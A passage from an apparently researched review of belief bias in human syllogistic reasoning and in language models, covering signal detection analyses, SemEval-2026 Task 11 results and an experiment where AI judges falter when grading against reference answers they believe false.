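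Attempts to make people think harder have had less straightforward results. Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, found that a hard-to-read font made people's reasoning less accurate, though in theory it should slow them down and make them more careful.

Logical reasoning may not always be slow. An argument's validity interferes with people's judgments of whether its conclusion is believable, which suggests that they don't work out the logic only after belief has supplied an answer. *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning* argues from the time people spend looking at each part of a problem that logical and belief-based reasoning run in parallel, and that people need extra time to resolve conflicts between them.

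*When fast logic meets slow belief* acknowledges that it has no simple explanation for why people would go by belief when the logical answer is available early. One possibility it suggests is that some answers come from logic and others from belief, and averaging them makes the mixture look like a single biased process. In the 1983 data, a person's answer to one difficult argument barely predicted their answer to another, so any such mixture would have to occur largely within the same person.

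### Detecting the conflict

The psychologist Wim De Neys has argued that people often sense a conflict between logic and belief even when they give the wrong answer. Much of the evidence comes from *base-rate problems*. For example, people learn that a group contains 995 lawyers and 5 engineers, and that a randomly picked member likes maths puzzles and is bored by politics. The description suggests an engineer, but the numbers make a lawyer far more likely. Many answer "engineer" and don't mention the numbers when explaining why.

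People who give the stereotypical answer don't seem to ignore the numbers completely, because they respond differently when the numbers conflict with the description. *Biased but in Doubt* describes a brain-imaging experiment by De Neys and colleagues in which the anterior cingulate cortex, a region associated with detecting conflict, was more active when the two disagreed. The increase was just as clear when people answered wrongly. In *Conflict Detection in Moderate Base-Rate Tasks*, people who gave the stereotypical answer to a conflict problem were also slower and less confident than people answering problems without a conflict.

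Researchers have found similar delays and doubts with syllogisms. De Neys proposes that people have logical intuitions as well as belief-based ones, at least for simple and common kinds of argument. *Conflict detection with invalid inferences*, a 2025 paper subtitled "All heuristics, no logic", calls this claim controversial. People might hesitate because they notice a surface feature that usually goes with validity. The first two experiments by Evans and colleagues in 1983 contained such a feature. In the valid arguments, "some" came before the same word in the premises and the conclusion, while in the invalid ones it moved to a different word. They removed this clue from half the problems in their third experiment and people did equally well without it, but other clues are harder to exclude.

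Someone who answers wrongly may still have noticed the logic but given it too little weight.

### Ability and willingness to say yes

The explanations so far mostly assume that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions than believable ones. This is hard to establish because the percentage of arguments a person accepts depends both on how well they tell valid arguments from invalid ones and on how willing they are to accept arguments in general.

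*Signal detection theory* is a way to separate the two. For example, if a smoke alarm goes off whenever someone makes toast, the owner can make it less sensitive, but it will then miss some fires. Changing the setting reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other, and only a better sensor can reduce both.

When applied to arguments, the theory assumes that each argument gives a person some impression of strength. Valid arguments seem stronger on average, but impressions vary, so some invalid arguments seem stronger than some valid ones. The strengths form two overlapping bell curves, one for valid arguments and one for invalid arguments. The person says "valid" whenever the strength exceeds a *threshold*. Ability is the distance between the centres of the two curves, and response bias is the position of the threshold.

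Researchers call the distance *d′* ("d-prime") and calculate it from two acceptance rates. Let *H* be the share of valid arguments that people accept and *F* the share of invalid ones. The function *z* turns a share into a number of standard deviations, the usual unit for the spread of a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) = 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. Then

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad \text{threshold} = -z(F)$$

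where the threshold is the distance above the average strength of an invalid argument. This version assumes that both curves have the same spread. The average acceptance rates from 1983 give:

| Conclusion | *H* | *F* | *z*(*H*) | *z*(*F*) | *d′* | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believable | 89% | 71% | 1.23 | 0.55 | 0.7 | −0.55 |
| Unbelievable | 56% | 10% | 0.15 | −1.28 | 1.4 | 1.28 |

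A person with no response bias would put the threshold halfway between the two centres, at about 0.3 for believable conclusions and 0.7 for unbelievable ones. The participants were much more lenient than this with believable conclusions and stricter with unbelievable ones. By this calculation, they were also twice as good at judging arguments with unbelievable conclusions.

### Whether the interaction is an artefact

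Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that the apparent difference in ability comes from the way researchers analyse the data. Researchers usually subtract one percentage from another, which assumes that when a person becomes readier to say yes, their acceptance rates for valid and invalid arguments rise by the same amount. This is generally false with bell curves. Suppose *d′* stays at 1. With the threshold halfway between the curves, a person accepts 69% of valid arguments and 31% of invalid ones, a gap of 38 points. If the threshold drops by one standard deviation, they accept 93% and 69%, a gap of only 24 points, even though their ability hasn't changed.

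To test this, Dube and colleagues also asked people how confident they were in each answer. These ratings make it possible to compare several thresholds for each person. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives a strict threshold, and adding less confident ones gives more lenient thresholds. Plotting *H* against *F* at each threshold produces a *receiver operating characteristic* (ROC) curve. A higher curve for one kind of argument would mean that people were better at judging that kind. The points for believable and unbelievable conclusions lay at different positions along the same curve. Dube and colleagues concluded that belief changes people's willingness to accept an argument but not their ability to judge it.

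The 1983 averages fit this conclusion less easily, because *d′* already allows for the curved relationship and still differs by a factor of two between believable and unbelievable conclusions. One ROC curve could pass through both pairs of rates if the strengths of valid arguments were about 1.7 times as spread out as those of invalid ones. But Trippas and colleagues reanalyzed 22 datasets and found that the two spreads were nearly equal, with ratios of 1.06 for believable conclusions and 1.09 for unbelievable ones. They also found that pooling different people's answers can make the spreads look more unequal than they are. The 1983 averages pool people who answered only a few problems each, so they can't settle the question.

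Karl Christoph Klauer and David Kellen replied to Dube and colleagues in 2011. They preferred a model in which a person either recognises whether an argument is valid or guesses, and belief can affect both steps. *On Belief Bias in Syllogistic Reasoning* (Klauer, Musch and Naumer, 2000) had used this kind of model and found that ordinary acceptance rates contain too little information to choose between the competing theories. Klauer and Kellen argued that the relationship between *H* and *F* is a straight line when people just answer "valid" or "invalid". In their reanalysis, the older model fitted the data better, and the results were consistent with misinterpreted necessity.

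They also objected that lowering the threshold for believable arguments produces the same pattern as keeping the threshold fixed while all believable arguments seem stronger. In the first case people demand less evidence, knowingly or not, and in the second they feel that they have more. Singmann and Kellen (2014) raised the same objection in *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning*.

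Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2017), in *A Two-Step Signal Detection Model of Belief Bias*, tried to separate these possibilities by showing 40 people only believable conclusions and 39 others only unbelievable ones. They reasoned that if believable arguments just seem stronger, each group would set its threshold to suit the arguments it saw, and the difference in acceptance rates would disappear. The difference remained, with the first group accepting 82% of valid and 58% of invalid arguments, and the second accepting 75% and 34%. Using their model, they found a difference in threshold but none in the ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones. This favours response bias, but not decisively, because both groups had practised on the same abstract arguments, which could have given them a common starting threshold.

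Another approach is to remove the threshold. *Using forced choice to test belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* showed people two syllogisms side by side and asked which one was valid, so a general readiness to say yes couldn't help them choose. It found no sign of belief bias. But when people could see only one set of premises at a time, they judged unbelievable conclusions more accurately. Apparently belief can also affect reasoning, depending on how the task is set up. *The neural correlates of belief bias* reports that Trippas and colleagues had found such an effect with complex syllogisms, unlimited time and people of higher cognitive ability.

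Averages over many people can also hide opposite tendencies. Trippas and colleagues had Cognitive Reflection Test scores for 182 people in one of the 22 datasets. The test has three questions with tempting wrong answers. If 100 workers make 100 widgets in 100 days, how long do 5 workers need to make 5? The tempting answer is 5 days, but the right one is 100. The 111 people who got at least one question right had a *d′* of 1.38 for unbelievable conclusions and 0.91 for believable ones. The other 71 had 0.49 and 0.55. The more reflective people seem to have checked unbelievable conclusions more carefully than believable ones, as mental-model theory predicts, while the rest were poor at judging both.

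There is therefore much stronger evidence that belief changes how readily people accept arguments than that it changes how well they judge them. Theories based on selective checking can't be the whole explanation, because they were designed to explain a difference in ability that many people don't show.

### When belief is good evidence

Outside the laboratory, it often makes sense to be suspicious of an argument with an unbelievable conclusion. If an argument is valid and its conclusion is false, at least one premise must be false too. More generally, for any valid argument,

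$$P(\text{all premises true}) \le P(\text{conclusion true})$$

Someone who gives the conclusion a 5% chance of being true can't consistently give the premises more than a 5% chance of all being true. They have good reason to look for a false premise, even if each one seems plausible.

The believability of a conclusion can also be evidence about whether the argument is valid. Suppose someone is sure of the premises and thinks an argument is equally likely to be valid or invalid. If the argument is valid, its conclusion must be true. If invalid arguments have true conclusions half the time, learning that the conclusion is true raises the chance that the argument is valid from one half to two thirds, and learning that it is false proves the argument invalid. A person who can't check every step perfectly should use this information. In signal detection terms, they should set a lower threshold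 for judging an argument valid when its conclusion is believable, which is roughly what people do.

This habit was useless in the 1983 experiment because valid and invalid arguments had believable conclusions equally often, but nobody told the participants this. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* (Trippas, Verde and colleagues, 2014) mentions a wider criticism of such research, that psychologists who treat formal logic as the only standard may misinterpret what people are doing.

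This defence explains why people might have the habit, but it doesn't make their answers correct, because the instructions told them to take the premises as true. Stephens and colleagues put a nonsense word in every premise, as in "No beers are krabbers", so that people had no opinion about the premises. Belief bias still appeared, so it isn't just a reaction to implausible premises.

### Predictions for human and machine judges

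These explanations also apply to a judge that compares an output with an objective. The output takes the place of the conclusion, and meeting the objective takes the place of validity. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of errors and a different remedy.

| Explanation | Expected errors | What should reduce them |
|---|---|---|
| Selective scrutiny | The judge misses faults in outputs that fit its prior | Making it check every output before it gives a verdict |
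| Misinterpreted necessity | The judge follows its prior where an output is compatible with the objective but doesn't meet it | Stating exactly what an output must do to pass |
| Mental models | Errors increase with the number of possibilities to consider | Asking for a counterexample before each acceptance |
| Dual processes | The judge follows its prior more often when it has to answer quickly | More time, or written working |
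| Response bias | The judge is equally able with all outputs but stricter with those it disbelieves | A choice between two outputs that fit its prior equally well |
| Rational use of belief | The judge treats a conflict with its prior as a sign of a mistake in the task | Saying that the conflict is deliberate |

Several of these explanations could be true of the same judge, and a remedy may work for more than one reason. For example, writing out its reasoning gives a judge both more time and more opportunity to check its work.

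De Neys's findings suggest measuring confidence as well as verdicts. A judge that detects a conflict but still follows its prior should be less confident in its wrong verdicts on incongruent items than in its verdicts on similar congruent ones. Researchers can gauge people's confidence by asking them or timing their answers, and can often gauge a language model's from the probability it assigns to each verdict. If that probability doesn't change when the objective does, the judge may not have taken the objective into account.

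## Language models on the same syllogisms and conditional tests

Checking whether an argument is valid is one of the simplest ways to judge by a stated standard. Logic determines the correct verdict, and researchers can compare language models with people by giving both the same problems.

### Early experiments with three kinds of problem

*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) was an influential early comparison. The first version tested only models, and the final version, published in 2024, added nearly a thousand people recruited online. The five models were Chinchilla, three versions of PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, all now long out of date.

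The classic problems from psychology appear in many articles and course materials, so a model may have seen them and their answers in training. The researchers therefore wrote new ones. They kept the logical form fixed and varied only the subject matter, which agreed with common knowledge, contradicted it or used nonsense words ("kleegs are smaller than feps").

The easiest problems were comparisons. Given "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", the model had to choose between "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows, and "seas are bigger than puddles", which is true in the real world. People and models both did well, and the content had no statistically significant effect on their accuracy.

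Content affected how people and all five models judged syllogisms. The main error was accepting invalid arguments with believable conclusions, the same error Evans and colleagues had found in 1983. In people and three of the models, validity also affected answers more when the conclusion was unbelievable. Chinchilla and the smaller PaLM 2 model did not show this interaction and answered mostly based on content.

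For the Wason selection task, the researchers wrote realistic rules, such as one requiring a passport for travel abroad, and arbitrary ones, such as one linking plural words with positive emotions. Everyone had to pick exactly two cards. People did no better than chance overall. The slowest 15%, who spent more than 80 seconds on the problem, beat chance only on the realistic rules. The models were generally more accurate than people and also did better with realistic rules, although the difference was only marginally significant for two of them.

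These results depended partly on how the researchers determined the models' answers. They measured how much each question raised the probability of each possible answer, rather than letting the models write freely. When they used the plain probabilities instead, several models called every syllogism valid. The other models still showed content effects, so the effect of content was more robust than the overall tendency to answer "valid".

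The analysis also used the probabilities to measure confidence. Models were less confident about unbelievable conclusions and about the comparisons and syllogisms that took people longer. This does not establish the conflict detection that De Neys described in people, because the analysis compared believable with unbelievable conclusions rather than congruent with incongruent items.

*FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (Akinfaderin and Diallo, 2026) describes two other studies from 2024 that found systematic errors. Eisape and colleagues found that even the largest PaLM 2 models were sensitive to the order of an argument's terms, which is unrelated to belief. Bertolazzi and colleagues found that heuristics from cognitive science could explain how models answered.

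### Fourteen models on 160 syllogisms

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh, 2026), released in December 2025, covers a much wider range of models. The study used 40 syllogisms and three variants of each: one with nonsense words, one with the premises in reverse order and one with both changes. The prompt defined a syllogism as correct if its conclusion follows from the premises, and asked for one word, "correct" or "incorrect". The researchers ran each of 14 models with four prompts and three randomness settings, and averaged the results.

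On average, the models were 10.8 percentage points more accurate on congruent items than on incongruent ones. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, but only about 1 point for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B. Two models had negative gaps, which would mean they did better when logic and belief conflicted.

Much of this variation probably has little to do with belief. Half the items used nonsense words, and Poddar and colleagues counted these as unbelievable. Their totals imply 18 valid believable items, 58 valid unbelievable, 20 invalid believable and 64 invalid unbelievable. A model that answered "incorrect" every time would be right on 64 of the 82 congruent items (78%) and 20 of the 78 incongruent ones (26%), a gap of 52 points.

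Llama 3.2 3B came close to doing this, accepting only 16% of the valid arguments and about 2% of the invalid ones. If it had accepted arguments at those rates regardless of their content, its gap would still have been about 43 points. The last column below gives the same calculation for other models.

| Model | Accuracy | Congruent | Incongruent | Gap | Gap expected if belief had no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
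| GPT-OSS-20B | 99.5% | 99.2% | 98.4% | +0.8 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.3% | 100.0% | 98.6% | +1.4 | +1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 88.9% | 95.0% | 82.5% | +12.5 | +2 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking | 72.7% | 86.3% | 58.3% | +28.0 | +30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.8% | 85.3% | 53.6% | +31.6 | +23 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 68.4% | 61.7% | 75.4% | −13.7 | −25 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 59.2% | 82.0% | 35.2% | +46.9 | +43 |

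Across all 14 models, response bias accounts for about 7 of the 10.8 points by this calculation. It also explains the strange result for Gemma 3 27B, which accepted 93% of valid arguments but also more than half of the invalid ones. This readiness to accept arguments should have produced a gap of −25, but the actual gap was −13.7, which suggests that belief shifted the gap about 11 points in the usual direction. Belief seems to have had a similar effect on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and almost none on the best models. These estimates are rough, and the nonsense items may dilute the effect because no one has beliefs about them.

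Model size explains little about the results. Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, and did far worse than GPT-OSS, which has about 20 billion. More accurate models tended to have smaller gaps. They also tended to rank higher on LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. Poddar and colleagues take this correlation as a sign that following instructions and reasoning formally draw on the same skill, but it could equally reflect better training in general.

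Training a model to reason at length is another plausible cause, but the study did not isolate its effect. Qwen3-Next Thinking, a reasoning model, was less accurate than the ordinary version because it rejected most valid arguments. Telling models to think step by step made hardly any difference. Giving them four worked examples, including one designed to expose belief bias, lowered average accuracy from 82.7% to 79.1%.

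### The SemEval competition and its score

SemEval, a long-running series of competitions in language technology, devoted a task to this problem in early 2026. SemEval-2026 Task 11 challenged teams to build systems that judge the validity of syllogisms regardless of content. It had four subtasks:

- **Subtask 1** asked whether English syllogisms were valid.
- **Subtask 2** added irrelevant premises, and systems also had to pick out the premises that the conclusion needed.
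- **Subtask 3** repeated the first in 12 languages, including Russian, Swahili and Telugu.
- **Subtask 4** combined irrelevant premises with the 12 languages.

Teams received 960 English syllogisms for training, each labeled for validity and believability. The test set for subtask 1 contained 191 more, split about equally among the four combinations of validity and believability.

The organisers measured the content effect by comparing a system's accuracy in these four groups. Write *A* for accuracy in percent, with V or I for valid or invalid and B or U for believable or unbelievable. The content effect is then the average of four differences:

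$$CE = \frac{|A_{VB}-A_{VU}| + |A_{IB}-A_{IU}| + |A_{VB}-A_{IB}| + |A_{VU}-A_{IU}|}{4}$$

The first two differences show whether believability changes accuracy on arguments of the same validity. The other two compare valid with invalid arguments, so response bias also affects them. A system that always answered "invalid" would score 0% on both valid groups and 100% on both invalid ones, giving it a content effect of 50. People in the 1983 experiments correctly judged, on average, 89%, 56%, 29% and 90% of the arguments in the four groups, which gives a content effect of 47.

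The final score combines accuracy and content effect:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{accuracy}}{1 + \ln(1 + CE)}$$

A system with 95% accuracy and no content effect scores 95/(1 + ln 1) = 95. With the same accuracy and a 5-point effect, it scores 95/(1 + ln 6), or about 34. Because of the logarithm, the score falls fastest when the effect is small, which led to odd results on the leaderboard.

At least nine of the 35 entries in subtask 1 had perfect scores. The system in 13th place made one mistake in 191 answers, which lowered its accuracy in one group by about 2 points and gave it a content effect of 1.06 and a score of 57.7. The system in 12th place made four mistakes, but they were spread so evenly over the groups that its content effect was only 0.02 and its score was 95.8.

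Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, worked out how large a content effect can arise by luck. Suppose a system's true accuracy is *a* in every group and each group has *N* arguments. The difference between two measured accuracies then varies around zero, with a standard deviation of $100\sqrt{2a(1-a)/N}$ points. Ignoring its sign, the difference averages $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times that amount, and so does the content effect:

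$$\text{expected } CE \approx 200\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{\pi N}}$$

With 98% accuracy and 48 arguments in each group, this comes to about 2.3 points, enough to cut the score by more than half. Kartáč and colleagues also simulated many such unbiased systems and compared them with the real entries. Only four submissions to subtask 1 had a larger content effect than chance would plausibly produce. The rankings are therefore weak evidence of which of the better systems were free of belief bias.

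### Systems that hand the logic to a program

Many of the leading teams did not use a language model to decide whether an argument was valid. Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used Google's Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each argument in a standard form with letters for its terms, so that "every rose is a flower" might become "All A are B". An ordinary program then identified which of the 256 possible forms the syllogism had and checked a table to see whether it was one of the 24 valid forms. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, used much the same method, and both teams had perfect scores on subtask 1.

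Gemini 3 Flash did nearly as well when it answered directly, with 98.4% accuracy and a content effect of 2.1. An unbiased system with the same accuracy would show about the same content effect by chance.

One of its mistakes is also open to dispute. Muhamad and colleagues give it as an example of a model accepting a conclusion because it is plausible:

> No bikes are cars.
> All bikes are vehicles.
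> Therefore, some vehicles are bikes.

The official label is "invalid". But the competition followed Aristotle in assuming that the things an argument mentions exist. If bikes exist and all of them are vehicles, then some vehicles are bikes. Kartáč and colleagues discuss an argument of the same form about birds, fish and animals. They explain that its conclusion follows, but the argument is labelled "invalid" because it lacks the proper structure of a syllogism. Gemini may have applied the ordinary meaning of validity rather than the organisers' narrower one.

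Kartáč and colleagues examined their system's 21 mistakes on 500 practice arguments and attributed ten to incorrect labels, nine to ambiguity about the type of logic and only two to the system. The organisers seem to have corrected the wrong labels in the final test, but six of the system's ten mistakes there still came from ambiguity.

Their experiments also help to show why handing over the logic works. They used a small model, Qwen3 4B, to translate arguments into logical formulas, and a theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic mechanically, to check them. They then compared this with two simpler methods on the practice arguments:

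| Method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B answers directly | 84% | 14.7 |
| Qwen3 4B translates, then decides from the formulas | 79% | 20.2 |
| Qwen3 4B translates, then the prover decides | 96% | 2.3 |

Formal notation did not help when the model still had to decide the answer itself. The formulas kept ordinary words as names, such as "computer(x)", so the content remained visible. Formulas may also have been harder for the model to reason about than sentences.

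A logic solver can also produce a large "content effect" without having any beliefs. Akinfaderin and Diallo had language models extract each argument's structure and a logic solver check that structure, with no information about the argument's subject. By itself, this method was right on about 98% of invalid arguments but only 52% of valid ones, and its content effect was 26. Extraction errors usually broke the link between premises and conclusion, which made valid arguments look invalid.

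Akinfaderin and Diallo therefore used the solver only as a tiebreaker, when five language model classifiers split three to two. It changed 30 verdicts, 19 of them correctly. The content effect fell from 3.4 to 2.9, but this drop is smaller than the variation between parts of their data. In their preliminary tests, GPT-OSS models scored no higher than 21, although Poddar and colleagues had found GPT-OSS-20B almost perfect. One possible reason is that Akinfaderin and Diallo counted any response without a readable answer as "invalid". Such details can evidently affect scores more than the choice of model does.

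Specialised training can work as well as a prover. In *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, Shaikh, Naqi and colleagues (2026) trained small text classifiers on tens of thousands of automatically generated syllogisms, some with meaningless symbols for terms. On subtask 1, even the version with no special measures against bias had a perfect score. In 12 languages, that version was 91% accurate with a content effect of 8.3. The score became perfect when they penalised uneven performance during training and added examples where relying on overlapping words gives the wrong answer. The combined task, with 12 languages and irrelevant premises, was harder, and their accuracy was 89%.

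*SEF-CLGC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues, 2026) reports that small models with much less training data reached about 91% accuracy on subtask 1 but a score of only 27.8. Most of their mistakes were accepting invalid arguments, and they made more mistakes on believable arguments than on unbelievable ones.

A system can therefore get a perfect score in this competition by looking up syllogisms in a table of 24 forms, or by training intensively on one kind of problem. A perfect score achieved in either way doesn't show that a general-purpose model can set its beliefs aside when it is given a new standard to apply.

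### Changing a conclusion when new facts arrive

A syllogism states all its premises at once, but everyday conclusions often have to change as more information arrives. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird will probably conclude that Tweety can fly, and should drop that conclusion on learning that Tweety is a penguin. Reasoning of this kind is called *defeasible*, and the suppressed inferences in Byrne's experiments on conditionals are a human example.

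*DERELAB* (Sadhu, Shahad and Marino, 2026) uses a program to generate tests of such reasoning with invented words like "Kitylu", so that models can't answer from knowledge of real birds. The model reads some general rules and a hypothesis, then receives new facts one at a time. After each fact, it must say whether the hypothesis holds, answering yes, no or unknown. In tests of *default* rules, which hold unless there is an exception, it must also say whether the fact strengthened the hypothesis, weakened it or made no difference.

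Nine models answered questions from 900 of these conversations, and none did well throughout. On default rules, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 judged the hypothesis correctly 64% of the time in the easier conversations and 55% in the harder ones.

Sadhu and colleagues measured what they call confirmation bias in cases where a model had just answered yes. They compared its accuracy when the next fact supported the hypothesis with its accuracy when the next fact defeated it. On default rules, nearly all the models were more accurate with supporting facts.

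Models could show this gap simply by ignoring new facts. After a yes, a supporting fact requires the same answer and a defeating fact requires a different one, so a model that ignored every new fact would be right in all the supporting cases and wrong in all the defeating ones. But several models correctly identified a fact as weakening the hypothesis and still failed to change their verdict, so in those cases they had not just overlooked it.

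Because the words are meaningless, the models were sticking to their own earlier answers rather than relying on world knowledge. This tendency differs from belief bias in syllogisms, but it could still affect a judge that reads a long record in stages and makes an early assessment of the work.

### How far the human comparison holds

The older models resemble people most closely. They accepted arguments more often when the conclusions were believable, did better on Wason problems with realistic rules, and tended to do worse on the individual syllogisms that people found difficult. Lampinen and colleagues found that this overlap in difficulty remained after they controlled for validity and believability, so models and people may have been responding to some of the same details of wording or logic.

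On the Wason task, however, models and people made different mistakes. People tended to choose the two cards named in the rule. Models did this less often, and more often chose a card to which the rule does not apply, like the K in the rule about vowels. The comparison is inexact because people clicked on cards one by one, while models had to give both cards in a single answer. With a different scoring method, some models' mistakes also looked more like people's.

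Nonsense words are also a poor control for this task. It's hard to tell whether a nonsense word is an example of a nonsense category, so the researchers used cards with "more" or "less" of an invented property. This may have made the nonsense problems more direct than the arbitrary ones, and the PaLM 2 models did about as well on some nonsense problems as on the realistic ones.

The best recent models no longer perform like people on simple syllogisms. People in the 1983 experiments did worse than chance on incongruent items, while Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no mistakes on them. When strong models fail, it is often because they misread the wording. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, misread a Spanish phrase meaning "it is not the case that every key is an object" as "no key is an object". These studies did not test the strongest models of late 2026, which have even less room to improve on this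 test.

Even when models and people make the same errors, the match is weak evidence of what causes them. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that models may either copy human mistakes in their training text, or learn for themselves that believable statements are more common in text and let this expectation influence their answers. The second explanation resembles how people may rely on belief because it is usually a good guide. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2026) reports that the way models internally represent validity and plausibility predicts the size of their content effects.

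Contamination, the presence of test material in a model's training data, could distort the comparison in either direction. A model that had memorised the answers to famous problems would get both congruent and incongruent items right, which would hide its belief bias. A model trained on many accounts of people failing those problems might instead reproduce their errors.

Memorised sentences can't explain most of the recent success. Poddar and colleagues adapted their syllogisms from published research, but the nonsense versions were new, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions about 99% of the time. The models may still have learned to recognise the valid forms of syllogism, which textbooks explain at length. A judge with a newly written rubric has no such list of correct verdicts to learn from, so near-perfect results on syllogisms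 are weak evidence that it will apply the rubric when its prior favours a different verdict.

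## Grading against a reference answer the judge believes is wrong

Grading an answer against a reference is usually easier than checking a syllogism. But in the experiment that Lee and colleagues published in January 2026, many judges that had graded almost perfectly began to fail when they believed the reference was false.

### The swapped references

Lee and colleagues used four sets of short factual questions. NQ-Open contains questions people typed into Google, PopQA covers people and things of varying fame, SciQ covers school science, and FreshQA includes facts that change over time. They took 1,000 questions from each of the first three and 452 from FreshQA.

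There were two main kinds of false reference. A *random swap* uses another answer of the same broad type, such as a different person or number. A *plausible swap* uses a false answer, written by GPT-5, that could fit the question, such as "glaciers" where the original says Iceland is made up of a series of volcanoes.

GPT-4o then wrote two candidate answers to each question, one giving the original answer and one giving the false answer as if it were true. Pairing each candidate with each reference gives four combinations. For example, when the question is about Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, the original reference is the tiger Shere Khan and the random swap is the actor Bing Russell. The last column shows how often GPT-4o gave the right verdict on each combination across all the NQ-Open questions with random swaps.

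| Reference | Candidate's answer | Right verdict | GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | Correct | 94.5% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | Incorrect | 98.5% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | Incorrect | 91.7% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | Correct | 26.8% |

The study's main measure is the accuracy gap, which is average accuracy with the original reference minus average accuracy with the swapped one:

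$$\text{gap} = \frac{94.5 + 98.5}{2} - \frac{91.7 + 26.8}{2} \approx 37.3$$

For a judge that knows the true answer, the gap is the difference between its accuracy on congruent and incongruent items. A judge that always follows the reference should have a gap of zero.

Thirteen models served as judges: three GPT models from OpenAI, three Llama models from Meta and seven Qwen models from Alibaba. They all received a widely used grading prompt that OpenAI wrote for its SimpleQA test. The prompt labels the reference the "gold target", gives examples of correct and incorrect answers, and requires a single-letter verdict.

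### Which verdicts go wrong

The size of the gap varied widely by model and dataset. On SciQ with random swaps, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by 41 points on SciQ but by 13 on PopQA. Larger models were not reliably better. With swapped SciQ references, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 was right 57% of the time, and the 72-billion-parameter version only 35%.

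An accuracy near 50% looks like guessing, but the two pairings with a swapped reference show something more systematic. These are the results for SciQ with random swaps:

| Judge | Rejects the original answer | Accepts the answer matching the reference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 14.0% | 49.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 87.5% | 25.6% | 56.5% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.1% | 47.1% | 35.1% |
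| Qwen3 4B | 91.2% | 18.3% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 24.0% | 92.7% | 58.3% |
| Qwen3 30B | 83.9% | 14.7% | 49.3% |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 74.6% | 94.4% | 84.5% |

Both columns show the percentage of verdicts that were correct according to the reference. A judge that ignored the reference and marked from memory would score 0% in both, because it would accept every true answer and reject every false one. GPT-4o instead usually rejected the true answer for contradicting the reference, and also rejected the false answer that agreed with it, roughly as if an answer had to be true *and* match the reference. Most of the judges without extended reasoning made the same kind of mistake.

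The small Qwen3 reasoning model's grading was closer to a rule of accepting any answer that was true *or* matched the reference. Either rule gives perfect results with the original references, so ordinary testing would never show which one a judge uses.

Reasoning helped the 30B model a great deal. The model accepted 94.4% of answers that matched the reference, up from 14.7%, but it still accepted about a quarter of the true answers that contradicted the reference. In the 4B model, reasoning mostly reduced one type of error while increasing the other, and average accuracy rose by less than four points. The reasoning and ordinary versions were trained separately, so other differences in training could also explain these results.

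### Evidence that belief is the cause

A judge might fail with a swapped reference because the reference is odd in some way unrelated to the judge's knowledge. Lee and colleagues ran three more tests to check this.

The most direct test used questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, and made the judge's answer the new reference. For example, when asked for a word meaning the separation of church and state, GPT-4o answered "secularism", while the dataset's answer was "separationism". This swap still changes the reference, but removes the conflict with the judge's belief. If judges had trouble with any changed reference, they should have failed here too. The results instead suggested that they had trouble when the reference conflicted with their beliefs.

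Another test, limited to questions about people, compared famous and obscure replacements. One swap named Dwayne Johnson as the actor who played the Elephant Man, and another named the little-known Jeong Ji-u as the father of a Malaysian politician. Every judge had a larger gap with the famous names. The judges' training data presumably contained enough about Dwayne Johnson to show clearly that the answer is wrong, but almost nothing about Jeong Ji-u that could rule the name out.

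The last test used FreshQA's labels for how quickly each fact changes. The gap was small for fast-changing facts, such as who currently holds a record, and larger for stable ones. This fits the same explanation, since models should know stable facts more firmly. The evidence is weaker than in the other two tests because the stable and changing questions also differ in subject and in the kind of answer they need.

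These results are good evidence that most of the failures are caused by the conflict between the reference answer and what the judge knows. They don't show whether the judge misunderstands the task or understands it but doesn't follow it. The grading prompt leaves some room for misunderstanding, because one of its rules allows an answer to hedge only if it contains "no incorrect information". A judge could reasonably take this to mean that a correct answer has to be true.

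### Telling the judge to follow the reference

If misunderstanding were the whole problem, a clearer prompt should fix it. Lee and colleagues tried several on GPT-4o. The "direct" prompt warned that the reference might differ from the judge's own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. Another prompt included worked examples with false references. A third asked for a short chain of thought before the verdict, and a fourth took a majority vote over several chains of thought. The table gives the accuracy gap under each prompt:

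| Questions and swap | Standard | Direct | Worked examples | Chain of thought | Chain of thought with voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Open, random | 37.3 | 22.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 42.7 |
| SciQ, random | 48.7 | 34.1 | 49.2 | 66.2 | 65.4 |
| PopQA, random | 27.1 | 18.5 | 25.9 | 15.7 | 16.7 |
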